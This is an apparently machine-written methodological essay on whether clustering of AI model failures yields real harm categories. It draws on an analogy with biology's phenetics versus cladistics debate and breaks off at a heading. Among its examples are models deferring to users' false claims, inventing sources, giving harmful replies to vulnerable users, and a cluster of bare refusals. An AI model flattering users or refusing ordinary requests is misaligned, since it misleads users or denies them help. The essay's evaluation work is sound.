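# Do automatically clustered model failures form meaningful harm categories?

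## How failures are turned into clusters, and what is claimed for them

Failure clustering uses an algorithm to sort an AI model's bad outputs into groups, so that people can see what kinds of mistake the model makes without reading every output. A failure is any output or action that a stated test or judge marks as wrong or unwanted, such as a false medical claim, a program that crashes, or a reply that encourages someone with an eating disorder to skip meals. Researchers who test large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text) collect thousands of these failures. A clustering algorithm compares the failures and puts them into clusters, whose members are more similar to one another than to the rest. A language model then usually reads a few failures from each cluster and names the cluster.

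Researchers use the named groups in very different ways. *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic* (Prakash, 2026) suggests, among other things, that safety teams use them to decide what to read first. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) presents its groups as "failure modes" of AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through multi-step tasks. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim of the three, presenting its clusters of 51,693 harmful chatbot replies as a taxonomy of fifteen failure patterns in four categories of AI-enabled harm.

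A harm category groups failures by the kind of damage they do and to whom. The clustering algorithm uses distances between descriptions of failures and has no measure of damage, so getting from those distances to a list of harms takes an argument with several steps.

### From a pile of failures to a list of names

Shaked and Nagisetty, who document their whole procedure, test AI agents on 97 long bioinformatics tasks, divided into 662 subtasks. A program scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a key. They sampled 150 subtasks and kept every attempt that scored below 0.7. They chose 0.7 because a threshold of 1 would count an answer with a single surplus gene as a failure, and 0.5 could let a mostly wrong answer pass. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had no answer key and used a language model as judge. They gave it each reply and a description of the scenario, but not the earlier conversation,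 and it marked 51,693 of 139,808 replies as making the user's situation worse. In both studies, the collected failures include any mistakes in the test as well as the model's mistakes.

The next step is to summarise, because an agent's transcript can run to hundreds of actions, most of which have nothing to do with the failure. Shaked and Nagisetty had a language model write a short account of each attempt and then rewrite it as one sentence without any gene, tissue, disease or file name. The result is a sentence such as "kept everything that passed a loose cutoff when the task called for a short list". They removed the names so that the algorithm would not group two attempts merely because both concern the same disease. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also warn in *PROBELLM* that comparing the questions alone tends to sort failures by subject and mix different errors together, so they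 join each question to a written description of the error. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues took neither precaution and compared the user's message and the model's reply unaltered. A failure's representation is whatever the algorithm compares, whether a summary, a raw reply or something else.

An embedding model then converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the chatbot study, each list has 4,096 numbers. The usual measure of likeness between two lists u and v is cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how teams of AI agents coordinate, instead uses an older technique that counts words and two-word phrases and gives extra weight to the rare ones. *FailureScope* (2026) represents a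 task mainly by which models pass or fail it, rather than by its text.

Many pipelines next reduce each of these lists to a few numbers. The common tool is UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which links each point to its nearest neighbours and then lays the points out in fewer dimensions so that linked points stay close. An older method, t-SNE, is used mostly for two-dimensional pictures. Shaked and Nagisetty used UMAP to reduce their data to five dimensions, with 15 neighbours per point. A common reason for this step is the concern that distances in so many dimensions carry little information. Prakash overstates this concern by writing that nobody can cluster embeddings directly, since Archiwaranguprok and colleagues clustered the full embeddings and used UMAP to draw the map.

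Reducing data to fewer dimensions with UMAP can distort the distances between points, as Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*. Wide gaps between clusters on a UMAP map are therefore poor evidence of wide gaps in the data. *PsychoSafe* (2026) adds that the method is partly random, so the same data can yield somewhat different clusters on another run. *HarmProfile* (2026) contains a t-SNE map of harmful model outputs, coloured by fifteen predefined harm categories. Most categories form coherent patches, which the paper takes as a sign of real semantic structure rather than shared vocabulary. The map cannot show which of the two is responsible, because texts about the same topic, such as privacy, also share vocabulary, and either kind of similarity would produce a patch.

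### Two ways of drawing the groups

Two algorithms do most of the grouping in this literature. With k-means, the analyst first picks the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns every failure to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle. It searches for the centres that make this sum as small as it can:

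Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of failure i and μⱼ is the centre of group j, so the sum is the total of each failure's squared distance from its nearest centre. This objective assumes that groups are roughly round, according to scikit-learn's *Clustering* guide. The algorithm also puts every failure in a group, however unusual the failure is. In *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, McInnes and Healy (2017) call this partitioning and reserve the word clustering for methods that may leave points out. They warn that when the data have no clear groups, a partitioning method returns a poor answer without any sign that it is poor.

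The choice of k, the number of clusters, matters, and teams make it in different ways. *TraceDance* (2026) follows the method of Clio, Anthropic's earlier system for summarising and grouping chatbot conversations, and simply sets k to 20. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried values from 2 to 15 and kept the one with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the next nearest one. *The Collaboration Tax* uses 16 because that was the smallest k at which a single family of tasks dominated each cluster. Because this rule chooses k to make the clusters match task types, the clusters can't be cited as a discovery that different tasks produce different failures.

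HDBSCAN (Hierarchical Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise) groups points that lie close together in crowded regions. It measures crowding around each point by the distance to, say, the fifth-nearest neighbour, which is small where points are crowded. It then redefines the distance between two points as the largest of their ordinary distance and their two neighbour distances, so they count as close only if they are near each other and both lie in crowded regions. As the algorithm lowers the distance at which it will link points, the collection splits into groups. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size, and when a group smaller than this splits off, its members drop out of the cluster. In its standard form, the algorithm keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of distances. Points outside the chosen clusters count as noise.

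The analyst no longer has to guess the number of clusters but must choose their minimum size, which has nearly as much influence on the result. The documentation of hdbscan, the standard software package, shows this on images of the ten handwritten digits. Raising the minimum from 15 to 30 merges some clusters, and at 60 only two are left. This is partly because a second setting, which controls how dense a region must be to count as a cluster, takes the same value as the minimum size by default. If the minimum size stays at 60 but the second setting returns to 15, the clusters are close to the original ones, minus a few small ones.

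Shaked and Nagisetty required at least 60 failed attempts per cluster and obtained 15 clusters containing 54% of all failed attempts. Two of the clusters (221 and 158 attempts) recorded tool outages, which were not the agents' fault. A third mixed attempts that ran out of time with attempts at a single task in which the agent used coordinates from the wrong version of a genome. They set these three aside, and the remaining 12 clusters cover 42% of failures. They attribute most of the remaining failures to one-off mechanisms too rare to form a cluster. That may be so, but this minimum would also prevent a mechanism behind 50 attempts from forming its own cluster. A large remainder is common with this method. Huang and colleagues report noise rates between 32% and 51% across five models.

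The last step is naming the clusters. Shaked and Nagisetty gave a language model the eight descriptions nearest the middle of each cluster and three from its edge for contrast, then edited the names by hand. They told the model that an algorithm had grouped the sentences by similarity, "so they should share one mechanism". A sceptic would want to test that claim, though the prompt does allow the model to declare a cluster incoherent. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up doctors' consultations, includes a useful check of its clusters against existing categories. The team planned to file each cluster under a category if at least 60% of its members already carried that category. None of the 17 clusters reached that threshold; the highest share was 53% and the median was 30%. A language model therefore chose where to place 16 of them and declined to place the other.

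Some teams give the language model a larger role in the grouping. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (Soroka, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) groups users' goals instead of failures. It starts k-means with too many groups and has a language model decide which ones to merge. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), the language model does the grouping itself, and its prompt tells it from the start to sort errors by the skill the tested model failed to show.

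### A toy data set

An invented example with a known right answer helps to separate the issues. Suppose a developer has 800 failures. Each has a topic, either medicine or programming, and a cause, either that the model deferred to a user's false claim or that it invented a source. Each of the four combinations of topic and cause has 200 failures.

| Topic | Cause | Code (topic, cause) | Example | Number |
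|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Defers to the user | (0, 0) | Agrees that antibiotics cure influenza | 200 |
| Medicine | Invents a source | (0, 1) | Cites a clinical trial that nobody ran | 200 |
| Programming | Defers to the user | (1, 0) | Agrees that Python lists start at position 1 | 200 |
| Programming | Invents a source | (1, 1) | Cites a manual page that does not exist | 200 |

Here, the failures on each topic are split evenly between the two causes, so knowing a failure's topic does not help identify its cause.

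Suppose the representation consists of only these two numbers, and the developer runs k-means with k = 2. If the groups follow topic, their centres lie at (0, ½) and (1, ½). Every failure is then half a unit from its centre, and the sum of squared distances is 800 × ¼ = 200. If the groups follow cause, the centres lie at (½, 0) and (½, 1), and the sum is again 200. No other division into two groups gives a lower sum, so which of these two the developer sees depends on where the algorithm started. With k = 4 the sum falls to zero and the algorithm recovers all four kinds, but a developer with real data does not know that there are four.

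### Six premises between a cluster and a harm

Someone who presents clusters as a list of harms relies on six premises, usually without stating them:

1. The representation captures what matters about a failure.
2. The data contain groups, which the algorithm has found and not merely imposed.
3. The groups recur when someone repeats the work with another sample, random seed or setting.
4. The groups agree with independent knowledge, or they help someone do a job.
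5. The members of each group share a cause.
6. Each group marks a distinct kind of harm.

Whether a failure's topic or its cause matters more depends on the purpose. A manager who has to send the 800 toy failures to the right experts needs to know the topic first, but an engineer who wants to repair the model needs the cause. In the chatbot study, the representation included the user's message, and the clusters largely follow what users were talking about. Scenarios about anorexia account for 94.3% of the category "Eating Disorder Enablement", and scenarios about homicide account for 87.1% of "Aggression Escalation". These groups may reflect the users' troubles more than the ways the models fail. One exception is a cluster of 810 replies that consists mostly of the bare refusal "I can't help with that". Meta's Llama produced 98.4% of the cluster, which does look like a particular model's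 way of failing.

Producing clusters does not show that the data contain natural groups, because k-means returns as many clusters as the analyst requests. Bennion and colleagues write that their material "naturally organizes into six distinct harm categories". That material consisted of prompts from five safety benchmarks and included no model failures. One method for choosing k pointed to five groups and another to six, and they treated the closeness of the two results as confirmation. A language model named the clusters, with an existing list of harms, the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy, to choose from. The study describes what the benchmarks cover, but it is weak evidence that harms themselves fall into six kinds.

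The toy data show that a clustering can find real groups without separating failures by cause. If the algorithm divides the 800 failures by topic, the groups will reappear in a fresh sample and agree perfectly with any independent record of which questions were medical. But each group contains 200 cases of deference and 200 invented sources, so a developer looking for a single defect behind "medical failures" would not find one. The same problem occurs with actual agents. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe tasks that end with a required file missing for different reasons, which need different repairs. In some runs the agent computed the result but stopped before saving it, while in others it tried to save the result and the attempt failed.

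The cause of a failure does not determine its harm either. A model that defers to a user about a drug dose may injure a patient, while the same deference about a list index makes a programmer lose an afternoon. An invented trial and a deferential answer can also lead a patient to the same wrong dose. Whether the harms are distinct needs checking too. Three of the fifteen patterns in the chatbot study have the same name, "Minimizing Emotional Distress". They differ in the conditions involved and in the models that produced most of the replies, which may justify separating them for some purposes, but it is not obvious that they are three kinds of harm.

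The number of premises that must hold depends on how the clusters will be used. Prakash proposes only that reviewers look through 20 topics instead of 10,000 separate log entries, starting with the topics that existing safety filters flag most often. This requires a roughly sensible representation and a grouping that saves time. If a cluster mixes two causes, the reviewer will probably notice on reading it. Even an arbitrary division of a continuous spread can help if it keeps the reviewer from reading fifty near-copies in a row. McInnes and Healy recommend clustering for the similarly limited purpose of exploration, as a source of hypotheses to check by other means.

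More ambitious uses of the clusters need more premises. Prakash also proposes tracking the size of each cluster over time as a warning sign. This requires the same groups to recur, or a change in the algorithm's output will look like a change in the model. An engineer who plans one repair per cluster needs the failures in each cluster to share a cause. A team that only wants to count injuries doesn't need a shared cause, since one harm can have many causes, but it does need a link between the clusters and damage, which the algorithm does not supply. A taxonomy meant to show what goes wrong, why, and who gets hurt needs all six premises. It must also account for the failures that the clusters leave out, which make up 58% of Shaked and Nagisetty's sample.

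## Classification by overall similarity: the dispute in biology

Biologists argued for decades over whether overall similarity can support a classification. Organisms, like model failures, resemble one another in many respects, and different sets of features can produce different groups. In the late 1950s several researchers proposed to settle such conflicts by calculation. They would record as many features of each organism as they could, weight every feature equally and use a fixed procedure to form the groups. This school became known as phenetics. Its main rival, cladistics, groups organisms by common ancestry and accepts only some resemblances as evidence of that ancestry.

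### The case for equal weights

The pheneticists began with a complaint about expert judgement. In 1961 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson listed eight steps in a taxonomist's work, from selecting specimens to naming groups, but added that practice involved "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking". Sterner (2014), in *Well-Structured Biology*, says this way of working frustrated outsiders who needed classifications but couldn't see how the experts had reached them. One was Peter Sneath, a bacteriologist who had sorted 38 strains of the genus *Chromobacterium* into two groups and wanted to know whether they were two species. Sneath (1986) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that he read up on taxonomic theory and found "very little logic in how classifications were made".

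Sneath's solution was to count all features equally. He reasoned that a feature seems important to an expert because it varies together with many others. If ten features of a bacterium vary together and an eleventh varies alone, the ten will dominate the calculation without any extra weight. Recording one feature ten times under different names could produce the same effect, so the pheneticists excluded logically redundant features.

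Sneath joined forces with Robert Sokal, a biologist at the University of Kansas with a strong interest in statistics, and in 1963 they published *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy*. In their method, a character is a feature with two or more possible states, such as teeth being present or absent. The researcher enters the characters of each organism in a table and then calculates a similarity for every pair. In the simplest version, the similarity of organisms a and b is

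S(a, b) = m / n

where n is the number of characters compared and m is the number on which a and b agree. A clustering procedure then joins the most similar organisms first and continues until it has produced a branching diagram, or dendrogram. Each step uses only the output of the step before. A taxonomist who dislikes the groups can start again with other characters but can't adjust the characters partway through. Evolutionary theory has no role until the groups exist, because Sokal and Sneath thought it circular to infer evolution from a classification that already assumed it.

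They also argued that such a table should reflect genetic similarity. They assumed that most characters depend on several genes and that most genes affect several characters. Their second assumption, the nonspecificity hypothesis, was that no large class of genes affects only one class of characters, such as those of the skeleton or the leaves. If both assumptions hold, any large set of characters is a fair sample of the genome, and m/n estimates the proportion of the genome on which two organisms match. Sokal and Sneath thought that even a hundred characters would probably reflect no more than 15% of a genome, but this did not worry them because a sample can estimate a proportion well even when it is a small part of the whole, as in an opinion poll.

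The same reasoning led them to expect similarities to stabilize as researchers added characters. For n independent characters and a true proportion p of matches, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.75, that is about 0.043 for 100 characters and 0.022 for 400. But the formula assumes that the characters come from a single population. If an insect's larval characters depend on different genes from its adult characters, 400 larval characters will give a precise estimate of larval similarity but little information about adult similarity.

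### The bee study

Sokal had come to classification through a bet. His colleagues in the entomology department were traditional taxonomists, and at lunch one day he wagered that he could classify organisms better with mathematics. Charles Michener, a leading expert on bees, agreed to have Sokal's results compared with his own classification of a group of solitary bees. By Sterner's account, Michener gave Sokal data on 122 characters of nearly a hundred species. Sokal compared the more than 4,600 pairs of species using tabulating machines and mechanical calculators.

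The result slightly improved on Michener's earlier classification, and Michener accepted it and became a co-author. He and Sokal concluded that the new methods "can be used to remove some of the subjective bias from taxonomy", as quoted in a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Sokal (2024). According to Sterner, they took another couple of years to realise that they had measured only likeness, not evolutionary history.

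The study is decent evidence that a calculation can match an expert who supplies the observations, but weaker evidence that the groups were correct. Michener had recorded the characters and also helped to judge the outcome, and nobody had an independent record of how the bees were related. Developers who read their own clusters of failures and find them sensible have similarly weak evidence that the clusters are correct.

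### Hennig's alternative

Willi Hennig, a German entomologist, had published a different programme in 1950, though his book appeared in English only in 1966. He wanted each group to contain an ancestor and all its descendants. Biologists call such a group monophyletic, or a clade. His method for finding clades depends on where a likeness comes from.

A shared derived character is a feature that arose in a group's common ancestor and passed to its members, as feathers did in birds. It is evidence that the group is a clade. Teeth are not evidence that lizards and crocodiles form a clade, because teeth are much older than either group and also occur in sharks and salamanders. Similarities that were not inherited from a common ancestor are called homoplasies, and the wings of birds and bats are the standard example. Homoplasy also occurs among close relatives. *From ground pools to treeholes*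 (Soghigian, Andreadis and Livdahl, 2017) examines the convergent evolution of habitat and body form in *Aedes* mosquitoes.

A small table shows how similarity and ancestry can give different groups. The salamander is the outgroup, a more distant relative that helps show which state of each character is older. The table codes the salamander's state as 0 and the changed state as 1.

| Character (changed state) | Salamander | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
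|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Warm blood | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Powered flight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Toothless beak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Walks on two legs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Short, fused tail bones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Four-chambered heart | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Muscular gizzard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lizard and the crocodile match on six of the eight characters, so their similarity is 0.75. The crocodile and the bird match on two, which gives 0.25, and the lizard and the bird match on none. A phenetic analysis therefore groups the lizard with the crocodile and excludes the bird.

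Cladists ignore the six agreements between the lizard and the crocodile, because both animals merely kept the older state. The six changes found only in the bird show how far birds have diverged but not which animal is their closest relative. The crocodile and the bird are grouped together because they share the changed form of the two remaining characters, the heart and the gizzard. Later cladists turned this reasoning into a count of evolutionary changes. If crocodiles and birds are closest relatives, the table requires eight changes, one per character. If lizards and crocodiles are closest, the heart and the gizzard must each have changed twice, for a total of ten. Cladists prefer the tree with fewer changes, and here fossils and DNA support it as well.

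Similarity suggests the traditional class of reptiles, which contains lizards and crocodiles but not birds. Yet the last common ancestor of lizards and crocodiles was also an ancestor of birds. Cladists reject such a group as paraphyletic, meaning that it contains an ancestor and only some of its descendants. They would also reject a class of "warm-blooded animals", because birds and mammals became warm-blooded separately, which makes the shared trait a homoplasy, a similarity not inherited from a common ancestor.

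A pheneticist could fairly object that the table is contrived, because it uses eight hand-picked characters where a real study would have a hundred. Adding characters reduces the influence of any odd choice, but it does not help when one lineage has changed greatly in many respects at once, as birds have, because most of the added characters will reflect the same divergence.

### Hull's objections and the pheneticists' replies

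In a 1970 review, *Contemporary Systematic Philosophies*, the philosopher of biology David Hull argued that nobody can observe characters without relying on some theory. Anyone who enters a bird's wing and a lizard's foreleg in the same column of a table has decided that they are the same part in different forms, and that decision draws on anatomy and usually on ideas about descent.

Sokal and Sneath had conceded some of this in advance. They wrote that attributes "are formally logical constructs" that change when the technique of observation changes, and that only specialists in a group could define its characters. They wanted to exclude speculation about evolutionary history rather than all theory. But because specialists define the characters, their judgement still goes into the table, and the later steps cannot correct it.

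Hull also denied that "overall similarity" is a single quantity, and the table above supports his view. The formula m/n counts a shared 0 as an agreement. Another common measure, the Jaccard coefficient, ignores shared zeros and divides the number of characters on which both animals have a 1 by the number on which at least one does. By this measure, the lizard and the crocodile score 0 and the crocodile and the bird score 2/8, so the same data now group the crocodile with the bird instead of the lizard. Relabeling the columns, for instance by writing 1 for "has teeth" instead of "has a toothless beak", may reverse the grouping again. The choice of characters matters at least as much. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that in the extreme case, where every possible property counts equally, any two distinct things are equally similar.

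The pheneticists answered that all these measures estimate the proportion of matching genes, and that some coefficients and sets of characters estimate it better than others. Whether overall similarity exists is then a factual question. If it does, large sets of characters from different parts of an organism should lead to roughly the same classification.

Hull's third argument, drawn from chemistry, was that a good classification depends on knowing which properties matter. Chemists found the periodic table by giving some properties of the elements more weight than others. Dmitri Mendeleev relied heavily on atomic weight and on how elements combine, and passed over colour and hardness. Physicists later replaced atomic weight with atomic number and explained why the order worked.

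Sokal and Sneath could reply that chemists wanted a classification for narrower purposes than theirs. They took from the botanist John Gilmour the idea that a natural classification uses as many attributes as possible and so serves a very wide range of purposes, whereas one built on a few chosen attributes serves only a few. Sneath's earlier point about correlation also applies. How an element combines is correlated with many of its other properties, so a classification that weights all properties equally might still reflect it. Sneath tried this in 2000, clustering elements by several dozen physical and chemical properties, and the clusters largely matched the main blocks of the periodic table. The result is impressive but only a partial answer to Hull, because by then chemists had spent more than a century learning which properties were worth measuring.

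A more direct reply is that phenetics never tried to recover ancestry. A contributor to an academic mailing list argues this in *Darwin-L Message Log 3:73* (1993), quoting Sneath and Sokal's second book, which evaluates relationships "purely on the basis of resemblances existing now in the material at hand". On this view, placing crocodiles with lizards is not a mistake, since living crocodiles look more like lizards than like birds. But the groups are then evidence only of resemblance, and anyone who uses them to draw conclusions about history needs a further argument.

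### Do different characters give the same groups?

Insects offer a good test of the nonspecificity hypothesis because a larva and the adult it becomes have the same genome but may look nothing alike. Rohlf (1963) applied the test to mosquitoes in *Congruence of larval and adult classifications in Aedes*. Michener, Sokal's partner in the bee study, later examined a group of bees whose larvae and adults had evolved in strikingly different ways.

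Most bee larvae grow up alone in sealed cells, but the larvae of allodapine bees share a burrow. In *Discordant Evolution and the Classification of Allodapine Bees*, Michener (1977) reports that these larvae are more varied in form than all other bee larvae put together, while most of the adults are "monotonously similar". Some allodapines live as parasites in the nests of their relatives. Their larvae still closely resemble those of the non-parasitic relatives, but the adults, which rarely or never visit flowers, have diverged sharply. A taxonomist would therefore place a parasite next to its host if working from larvae, but far from it if working from adults.

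Michener divided 269 variables describing bees into four sets, covering larvae, pupae, the outside of the adult and the male genitalia, and laid them over a diagram of the bees' ancestry. He concluded that phenetic classifications, which group organisms by overall similarity, would be "exceedingly different" for the four sets, presumably because each set had responded to different environmental conditions. Any phenetic classification was also likely to change when new kinds of character became available. He thought a hypothesis about ancestry should be more stable.

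One group of bees with unusual larvae can't show how often characters disagree, but a broader survey, *Taxonomic Congruence* (Crisci, 1984), reports that researchers comparing classifications of the same organisms had rarely found perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement came from the methods of comparison, and some arose because different parts of an organism can evolve at different rates. These findings undermine the idea that a classification can be based on any large set of characters, although perfect agreement is a demanding standard and Sokal and Sneath had claimed only that their hypotheses were largely correct in most cases.

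Crisci also explains why disagreement is a different problem for each school. All the characters of a species share one history of branching, so a cladist who gets different trees from larvae and adults knows that at least one tree is wrong. Those characters need not share one pattern of resemblance, so for a pheneticist both results may be correct, with the bees' larvae similar in one way and the adults in another. The disagreement then doesn't refute phenetics, but accepting it means giving up the single overall similarity that the method was supposed to estimate.

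Researchers then argued over which school's methods gave more stable results. In 1978, Mickevich compared eight methods on nine data sets and found in favour of cladistics. Rohlf and Sokal questioned her design, and she replied with modified methods and new results. Rohlf, Colless and Hart then reanalysed the data in *Taxonomic Congruence* (1983). The exchange is a poor basis for ranking the schools because the two sides did not agree on how to measure agreement between classifications. Michener's bees are more informative because the reason for the disagreement is visible in how the bees live.

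### How the dispute ended

The outcome of the dispute varied by field. The usual account, that cladistics won, is roughly right for zoology, where most taxonomists now expect a formal group to be a clade. Sterner reports that microbiologists valued numerical taxonomy highly and botanists moderately, while zoologists used it only occasionally. Microbiologists had a practical use for it because laboratories often need to match an unknown strain to a known group. In 1986 Sneath wrote that computer identification was becoming the norm in modern diagnostic instruments.

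Sterner's history also gives reason to doubt that one complete system replaced another. Cladists kept the table of characters at the start and the branching diagram at the end, and disagreed mainly about how to get from one to the other. Sokal himself worked with Joseph Camin on an early numerical method for inferring ancestry. James Farris, later a leading cladist, presented his own method as a better solution to the same computational problem, and he agreed with the pheneticists about using many characters. Most working taxonomists were less divided than the theorists and borrowed from both sides.

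Some cladists think that too much of phenetics survived. Mooi, Williams and Gill (2011) titled an editorial *Numerical cladistics, an unintentional refuge for phenetics*. Joseph Felsenstein, who works on the statistics of inferring evolutionary trees, thinks instead that the trees themselves became central and that it is "nearly irrelevant how they are then used in taxonomy". *The Great Phenetic Revival 2 Revisted* (2007), a blog post, quotes this remark to dispute it. If Felsenstein is right, the quarrel over classification was never quite resolved, and many biologists moved on to questions about evolutionary history that they could answer with data.

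Michener did not become a pure cladist either. He warned that a classification based on ancestry alone would either lump very dissimilar bees together or separate very similar ones, and he considered both results inconvenient and contrary to what biologists knew about the animals.

The botanist Brent Mishler, whom Sterner quotes, estimated that a systematist spends 95% of the time gathering and analysing characters and less than 5% turning the table into a tree. Theorists in the dispute had put by far the most effort into building the tree, although even a refined procedure cannot make a tree better than the characters behind it.

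### Mechanism in the place of ancestry

For model failures, the counterpart of ancestry is mechanism, the cause whose removal would prevent the failure. Clustering embeddings resembles phenetics because the algorithm uses all the numbers in each embedding without being told which of them reflect a cause. The numbers are not equally important in practice, since the embedding model's training determines which differences between texts have the most effect. Classifying by mechanism resembles cladistics because a similarity counts as evidence only when it points to a shared cause.

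The lizard and the crocodile correspond to failures that look alike for reasons unrelated to what went wrong. In the toy data from the previous section, the two kinds of medical failure share a vocabulary, but the deferential medical answers belong with the deferential programming answers. Homoplasy corresponds to the *ProbeAgent* runs that ended without the required file for different reasons. Clustering by final state alone would treat those runs as the same.

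Engineers could also borrow the idea of an outgroup, which would mean collecting a model's correct answers as well as its failures. The salamander showed which features were too widespread to link the lizard with the crocodile, and correct answers can show which features are too widespread to link the failures. If every failure in a cluster has a confident tone, but the model's correct answers on the same subject sound just as confident, the tone is poor evidence of a shared defect. Features that appear much more often in failures than in correct answers are better clues to a cause, though few will separate the two perfectly.

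As a further check, based on Michener's bees, a developer could cluster the same failures twice, once by the user's messages and once by the model's replies, and compare the groups. In the toy data, a description of the question would sort the failures by topic, and a description of the error would sort them by cause. Neither grouping would be an artefact, but neither would represent the failures' overall similarity. Adding more descriptions of the questions would not reveal the causes, just as a taxonomist learns little about adult bees by adding larval characters.

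Paraphyly also has a rough parallel in model failures. Suppose a team takes the cases where deference led to a dangerous drug dose, labels them "medical harm" and files the rest under "deference". The "deference" group is like the reptiles without the birds, because it contains only some of the failures that one defect produces. An engineer who uses that group to estimate the size of the defect will underestimate it. A safety team may still have good reason to keep the dangerous cases separate, as Michener had for separating bees that ancestry alone would group together.

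The comparison with biology fails in three places, and the most basic is that failures do not descend from one another by branching. Species do, apart from complications such as hybrids and genes that pass between bacteria, so cladists can expect one nested set of groups and can treat conflict between characters as a sign of error. Failures need not form a nested set. The toy data form a grid of two topics by two causes, and any tree must arbitrarily put one division above the other. A model can inherit a defect when developers build it from an older model, but this gives a family tree of the models rather than the failures.

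A failure can also have several causes at once. An agent may accept a user's false claim because it tends to defer and its search tool is down, and fixing either problem would have prevented the mistake. Such a failure belongs in two mechanism groups, but k-means and the standard form of HDBSCAN put it in one at most. Even with a perfect representation, they could not recover every group an engineer needs.

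Developers have one advantage over taxonomists, however, because they can rerun the process they are studying. Biologists cannot rerun the evolution of birds to see whether the four-chambered heart appears again, so they have to infer ancestry from what survives. A developer can repair the search tool or remove the false claim from the prompt, run the same tasks several more times and count how many of the failures disappear. If half of a cluster disappears and half remains, its members did not all depend on that cause, however similar their descriptions were.

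## How the description of a failure decides its group

Before an algorithm can compare two failures, someone has to decide what to record about each. Hull argued that this choice brings theory into a classification of organisms, and the pheneticists hoped to limit its influence by recording as many features as they could. Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, published in 1969, shows that at the limit of this strategy, when every possible property counts, any two distinct things share exactly as many properties as any other two. The name comes from Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

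The four kinds of failure in the toy data illustrate how the proof works. A property here is any rule that gives a yes or a no for each kind, and two rules that give the same four answers count as one property. There are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 properties. Two kinds share a property when the answer for both is yes. The other two kinds can each have either answer, so any two kinds share 2 × 2 = 4 properties.

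| Pair of kinds | Properties that both have |
|---|---|
| Medical deference and medical invention | Medical; medical or deferential; medical or inventing; a failure |
| Medical deference and programming deference | Deferential; medical or deferential; programming or deferential; a failure |
| Medical deference and programming invention | Both medical and deferential, or neither; medical or inventing; programming or deferential; a failure |

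Another four properties apply to neither member of a pair, so every pair agrees on 8 of the 16. The pheneticists' measure m/n is therefore 0.5 for every pair. The Jaccard coefficient, which ignores shared absences, is 4/12 for every pair. Adding more kinds does not make some pairs more similar than others, because any two of k kinds share 2ᵏ⁻² of the 2ᵏ properties.

Logic alone gives no reason to exclude the property "both medical and deferential, or neither", though it may seem too contrived to record. Suppose someone calls such failures "matched" and treats "medical" and "matched" as the basic properties. "Deferential" then seems contrived, because it means "both medical and matched, or neither". The reason to prefer "deferential" has to come from outside logic. For instance, a developer can train a model to defer less, but nobody knows of a repair for matched failures.

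The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the same kind of count in 1972 to argue that "similar" means very little until someone says in what respect things are similar. In one of his examples, a bystander at an airport may compare luggage by shape and colour, a passenger by owner and destination, and the pilot by weight. They will disagree about which bags are most alike, and none of them is mistaken. Once someone names the respect, Goodman thought, the word "similar" adds little, because "these bags are similar in weight" just means they weigh about the same.

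Classification depends on the chosen features, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. When loading an aircraft, for example, it makes sense to compare bags by weight rather than colour. A developer can likewise choose features for a job and check whether the resulting groups help with it. Once the features are chosen, which failures lie close together is a matter of fact, and an algorithm may find groups that nobody expected. But the developer can't present the groups as simply what the data contain without saying which features were used.

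Using an embedding still involves this choice. Companies often train embedding models for search, where the goal is to find texts about a given subject, so topic has a large influence on the distances between texts. That goal has little to do with diagnosing failures.

### A weight that changes the groups

The toy data show how abruptly the choice can matter. Take two failures of each kind, eight in all, and let w be the weight of topic, somewhere between 0 and 1. The squared distance between two failures is

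d² = w(topic difference)² + (1 − w)(cause difference)²

where each difference is 0 or 1. Suppose k-means divides the failures by topic. As before, every failure differs from its centre by ½ in cause alone, which now adds (1 − w) × ¼ to the total. For eight failures, the cost is 2(1 − w). The same reasoning gives a cost of 2w for a division by cause.

| Weight of topic (w) | Cost of dividing by topic | Cost of dividing by cause | Cheaper division |
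|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.40 | Cause |
| 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.98 | Cause |
| 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.02 | Topic |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.60 | Topic |

No other division into two groups ever has the lowest clustering error. Separating one kind of failure from the other three gives an error of 4/3 whatever the weight, and pairing the kinds that differ in both respects gives an error of 2.

The best groups therefore change at w = 0.5. Moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 barely changes any distance, yet a failure's old group does not help predict its new one. The developer also cannot choose w by looking for the best fit, because the clustering error falls to zero both at w = 1, where the algorithm ignores cause, and at w = 0, where it ignores topic. Ignoring a feature always makes the groups look tidier, because it removes the differences that the feature records.

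*FailureScope* sets a weight of this kind explicitly and tries several values. Most developers never set one explicitly, but their descriptions still contain one. If a table has three columns that vary together with topic and one column for cause, the effect is the same as w = 0.75. A long question followed by a short note on the error probably has a similar effect, although an embedding model doesn't simply count words.

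### Adding the error to the question

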